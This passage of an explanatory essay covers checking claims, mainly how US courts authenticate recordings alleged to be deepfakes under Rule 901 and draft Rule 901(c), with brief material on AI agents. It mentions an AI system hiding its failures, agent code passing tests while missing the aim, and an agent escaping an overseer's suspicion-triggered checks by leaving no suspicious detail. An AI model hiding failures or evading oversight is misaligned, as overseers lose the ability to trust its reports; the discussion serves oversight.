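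If each data-analysis statement has an independent 85.5% chance of being reproducible, a report with ten such statements will be fully reproducible 21% of the time. A reader who has time to check only a few statements should start with the interpretations, because they fail most often and nobody can check them by rerunning the code. Newer systems may do better, and 102 statements are too few to measure any system precisely.

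Replication would be faster with another AI system, but that system's errors might overlap with the first one's, as AI judges' errors do.

### Passing the test and missing the aim

A result can pass every check and still not be ready to use. In 2025, METR gave an AI agent 18 real programming tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to use as submitted. The tests did not check for common problems such as missing documentation and code that other programmers would have trouble maintaining.

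This can happen without any cheating. A test stands in for an aim, and training or repeated attempts tend to improve whatever the test measures. Before she sees the results, the overseer can write down everything she wants, including what she can't test automatically, and then have a person review a sample for those qualities.

The agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed its test completely, but Buzzard's project also aims to add general tools to Mathlib and to write an explorable guide to the modern proof. The agents' proof follows an older route, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file word for word. According to Xena, the proof's mathematical content "tells us essentially nothing", because number theorists already accepted the theorem. The proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true and that AI can formalise such proofs,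 but not that people will find this one useful to read.

### Events that happen only once

These methods suit mathematics, code and experiments that somebody can repeat. Most disputes in newsrooms and courts are about something that happened once and that a verifier can't repeat, such as whether a man signed a contract or an employee said something in a meeting.

The seeds of the NIST curves are an unusual exception, because an ordinary conversation or payment leaves nothing that a stranger could recompute later. Somebody at the NSA generated each seed at a particular moment in the 1990s, and a stranger could repeat the process nearly thirty years later because the program always gives the same output for the same clock reading, and the published result was far too long to match by accident.

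Motives are even harder to check, because different motives can lead to the same act. An overseer can put an AI system in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it hides a failure. She learns how the system tends to behave, which is useful, but not why it hid any particular failure.

Sometimes a reporter can still test part of a claim. The poster in the food delivery hoax alleged that the company held back standard orders to make priority orders look faster. Reporters could have placed hundreds of standard and priority orders at the same restaurants at the same times, and measured how long the finished food waited for a driver. Other newsrooms could have repeated the test without knowing who the source was. But a longer wait for standard orders might only have meant that priority orders had used up the available drivers. Reporters would still have needed a witness or an internal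 record to find out whether someone at the company had decided to hold standard orders back.

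## How courts assign the burden of proving authenticity

Courts often have to decide what happened in an event that nobody can repeat, and they rely on the parties' recordings and documents. Before a jury sees such an item, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. The rules of evidence set how much proof this first requires and what the other side must do before the judge asks for more.

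### The usual threshold

In US federal courts, the party offering an item as evidence (the proponent) must show that it is authentic. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent needs only enough evidence "to support a finding" that the item is what he claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. If so, the jury sees it and decides whether it is genuine after hearing both sides. A judge who thinks a letter has a 35% chance of being genuine should still admit it if a reasonable jury could disagree with her.

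Rule 901(b) lists common ways to meet this standard. A witness who knows the item can identify it, or someone familiar with a person's handwriting or voice can recognise it. The item's own features and the circumstances can also be enough. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and certified public records, don't need a witness to authenticate them. Since 2017 the rule has also covered copies of digital files if a qualified person certifies that they match the original, usually by comparing hashes. A matching hash shows that the copy is faithful, but the original may still be fake.

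Iowa has a similar rule, which its Supreme Court applied in *State v. Amyda*, described in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. The defendant argued that authentication required a witness to the events or someone who could explain how the recording was made, and that AI can now produce convincing fakes. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video and upheld his conviction.

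Her testimony excluded many possible forgers, because a stranger with an image generator would not have known what her bedroom or the tattoo looked like. It was weaker evidence against a forger who had photographs of both.

### A sincere witness can vouch for a fake

A witness who only recognises a face or a voice provides much less support, because a forger tries to make the person recognisable. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners judged a real voice and its AI clone to be the same person about 80% of the time.

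Suppose a friend of the defendant would recognise his voice in 95% of genuine recordings and 80% of cloned ones. Her recognition has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it only raises belief that a recording is genuine from 50% to 54%. Under Rule 901(a), her testimony would normally be enough to put the recording before the jury. The threat of a perjury charge doesn't help, because the friend believes what she says. Cross-examination may not help much either.

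Someone who took part in a recorded conversation can compare the recording with their memory of it. But a forger can change one sentence in an otherwise genuine recording, and few people remember the exact words of a meeting a year later. Delfino, a law professor who wants a stricter rule, argues that neither witnesses nor metadata checks may be enough to detect AI manipulation (2025).

### Two steps in draft Rule 901(c)

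The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposes changes to the federal rules. In May, its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out a possible new rule for deepfakes. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee had not approved the draft but wanted it ready in case courts came to need it. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence.

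1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is a fabrication. Pointing out that deepfakes exist is not enough.
2. If the challenger does so, the judge admits the item only if the proponent persuades her that it is more likely than not authentic.

In one sentence of Furman's summary, the "opponent" must prove authenticity at the second step. This appears to be a slip, since the opponent is the challenger, and both the rule text and the explanatory note place that burden on the proponent.

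The second step raises the standard of proof and requires the judge to decide for herself whether the item is authentic, rather than whether a jury could believe it is. According to the explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at this point, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still tell the jury that it is fake.

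| What the two sides present | Under Rule 901(a) | Under draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| A witness recognises the people in a video, and the challenger says only that it could be a deepfake | The jury sees it | The jury sees it |
| The same witness, but the challenger has real evidence of fabrication | The jury probably sees it | The judge probably excludes it |
| The challenger has real evidence, and the proponent has the original phone and an outside record of the file | The jury sees it | The jury probably sees it |

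Minutes attached to Furman's report mention two rulings that Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, thought the draft would change. In Virginia, a federal court accepted witness testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had adequately authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that this ruling would make proponents prove in every case that their evidence was not a deepfake.

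The committee has also drafted a Rule 707 for evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial recognition match, when no expert presents it. The court then has to consider whether the system is reliable, whereas the dispute over a deepfake is about whether the item came from a machine.

### Evidence for and against one recording

At the committee's May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could satisfy the first step if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that a challenger could point to other signs, such as the device a file came from. In September he proposed a longer list of eight signs, which Brinsa (2026) summarises in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, the proponent's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts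 the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what somebody can see or hear in the recording.

These signs differ greatly in strength. Suppose that 2% of recordings offered in court are fake, and that metadata is missing from 90% of the fakes and 60% of the genuine recordings, which lost it when people sent them through messaging apps. Missing metadata then multiplies the odds of fabrication by only 1.5, so the probability rises from 2% to 3%. To reach 50%, the challenger would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 49, or by 9 if 10% of recordings were fake. The first step is therefore harder when the judge thinks fakes are rare.

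Now suppose the challenger obtains office door records indicating that the defendant was not in the building at the time of the supposed conversation. Such a conflict might arise for 30% of fakes and, because door records contain errors, for 0.5% of genuine recordings. The conflict is therefore 60 times as likely if the recording is fake, which raises the probability of fabrication from 2% to 55%. The challenger has now met the first step, and the recording has a 45% chance of being authentic.

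If the proponent calls the friend who recognises the defendant's voice, the probability that the recording is authentic rises only from 45% to 49%, so the judge should exclude it. Suppose instead that a cloud storage company confirms it received the file that same evening, and that it could confirm this for 60% of genuine recordings but only 2% of fakes. The probability then rises to 96%. A second person who recognised the voice would have added very little, because a good clone would probably fool both witnesses.

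Furman worried that the first step might sometimes be too easy. A defendant could swear that he was not the man in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient. A guilty defendant may be almost as willing as an innocent one to swear this, so the denial alone should rarely be enough.

A judge can also spot a fake without help from the challenger. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a witness's oddly still face, and in September 2025 she dismissed the lawsuit as a penalty for the plaintiffs' fakes. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI but not proved it, and she refused.

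### When people call genuine recordings fake

The first step also protects genuine evidence. When the public learns about deepfakes, dishonest people can more easily dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage for which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend." In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument because it would have let any famous person avoid responsibility for their public statements.

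General doubt about recordings can weaken one as evidence even if nobody finds a fault in it. Suppose that a video of the crime turns up in 50% of cases where the defendant is guilty, and that an innocent defendant faces such a video only if somebody has faked it. A juror who puts the chance of a fake in an innocent defendant's case at 1 in 1,000 should give the video a likelihood ratio of 500. A juror who has read a lot about deepfakes and puts the chance at 1 in 20 should give it a ratio of only 10. If both jurors initially thought guilt was 50% likely, the first is now 99.8% sure of it and the second is only 91% sure, which may leave a reasonable doubt.

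Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. A politician who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when participants had only read about the scandal, but the denial did little when they had seen video of it. The experiments predate today's video generators, so people may now be readier to believe such a denial. They also concern voters, whereas jurors hear both sides under a judge's supervision. Participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's experiment were too ready to reject genuine videos, but nobody was trying to persuade them either way. Neither study shows how often juries wrongly reject genuine recordings.

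Judges already have ways to limit the effect. Furman's report cites a 2019 appeal in which a defendant had wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. The trial judge refused because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In another case, a court overturned a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

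### Why the committee has waited

The committee has worked on AI since 2023 but has seen few disputes over deepfakes. In the survey of federal judges mentioned earlier, 15 of the 931 who replied had seen a deepfake challenge, most of them only one. The response rate was 45%. The survey covered challenges to photographs, video and audio, but not to documents.

The replies gave some support to both sides. Among the judges who had never handled a deepfake challenge, 82% would require the challenger to make some initial showing, as in the draft. A narrow majority of them also wanted the rules changed.

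A challenge also requires somebody to suspect that the evidence is fake. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that became the basis for a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without a public explanation, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that generative AI produced the material.

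Fabricated evidence may also be easier to find in state family courts than in federal courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images. People in family disputes often hold private photographs and messages that they could alter, and many cannot afford a forensic examiner.

In May the committee decided to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers before going further. Even if it had published the draft for comment that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

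At the hearing in Boston on October 15, 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Meta, along with independent researchers and a forensic examiner, gave the pessimistic view of detection described earlier. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project because of concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Federal courts therefore still decide disputes over deepfakes under Rule 901(a), without the additional steps.

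Ontario has moved further. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to release them in November. Ontario's existing Evidence Act has a low threshold like the American one, but it also makes courts presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that some electronic records were stored reliably. The presumption applies if the opposing party kept the record, or if an outside business kept it routinely and not under the control of the party offering it. This favours records that the party offering them had little chance to alter.

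### The case for acting now, and the case against

Supporters of a stricter rule argue that judges need a consistent test before many more deepfakes arrive. In a Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog post, Mitchell finds very few rulings on alleged deepfakes but "staggeringly inconsistent results" among them. She adds that Rebecca Wexler, a law professor who once opposed a special rule for generative AI, now favours a change.

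Several proposals would tighten the rules. Delfino proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she complained that the committee had dismissed her idea out of hand. The retired judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist Maura Grossman suggested that the challenger should first have to show that an item was more likely than not fake or altered. The proponent could still get it admitted by showing that its value as evidence outweighed the harm to the challenger. In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra (2024) also discusses requiring corroboration. Draft 901(c) requires less of the challenger than Grimm and Grossman's proposal, but would exclude an item that the judge thinks is probably fake.

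Opponents on the committee replied that courts have long dealt with forgeries and that knowingly presenting one is a crime. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage more challenges, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also doubted that judges would do better than juries if deepfakes are so hard to detect. Furman thought AI fakes were different from older forgeries because they are easy to make and hard to detect, and because fake audio or video can have an outsized effect on a jury.

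A stricter rule could also hurt honest people who have no better evidence. The woman in *Amyda* had received the video from somebody else, and police could not find the device. If the defendant had produced some plausible evidence of fabrication, the prosecution might have failed the second step even though the video was genuine. The person who wants a video excluded may also hold the evidence that would settle whether it is genuine.

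For similar reasons, companies may worry about having to keep and produce more records. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, raised the issue before the October meeting. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, LCJ asked whether either draft was needed and how to make the rules workable for litigants and companies.

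Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that oversees all the federal rules, also questioned the draft's focus on AI, asking why the same steps should not apply to every alleged forgery. Capra thought this would unsettle the law on other kinds of evidence, such as social media posts. But a challenger may be able to show that a recording is false without knowing how somebody made it. In the Texas case, uncertainty about AI could have kept a challenger from using the draft. A rule that depends on the forger's tools seems hard to justify, since the court needs to know whether an item is authentic.

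### Deciding when to demand more

The two steps are a sensible default for anyone who receives more claims than she can check thoroughly. She accepts ordinary support at first and demands more when something specific counts against an item. In an invented example, parties offer 1,000 recordings, 20 of them fake. If the court sets a low threshold for every recording, witness testimony is enough to get them all admitted. A high threshold for every recording would exclude 90% of the fakes (18), but also 20% of the genuine recordings (196), because their owners have lost the original file or never had it.

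Suppose that, under a two-step rule, challengers can meet the first step for 60% of the fake recordings and 3% of the genuine ones. Only those recordings then face the high threshold.

| Rule | Fakes admitted | Genuine recordings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold for all | 20 | 0 |
| Two steps | 9 | 6 |
| High threshold for all | 2 | 196 |

Applying the high threshold to every recording keeps out about seven more fakes than the two-step rule, but it also excludes 190 more genuine recordings. It is the better choice only if admitting a fake does more than 26 times as much harm as excluding a genuine recording. But the figures support Shapiro's concern about undetectable fakes. If challengers could meet the first step for only 10% of the fakes, the two-step rule would admit about 18 of the 20.

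A reporter should be careful about copying the court's low first threshold. The parties in a lawsuit are usually known, face penalties for lying, and have an opponent looking for flaws in their evidence. None of this applies to an anonymous source with an AI generator, so the reporter has reason to start by asking for something harder to fake, such as a witness she can find herself.

An overseer of AI agents is in a similar position, because usually nobody is arguing the other side. If she checks further only when she sees a suspicious detail, an agent that leaves none will never reach the second step. She can also check reports at random, holding some to the higher standard even when nothing looks wrong.
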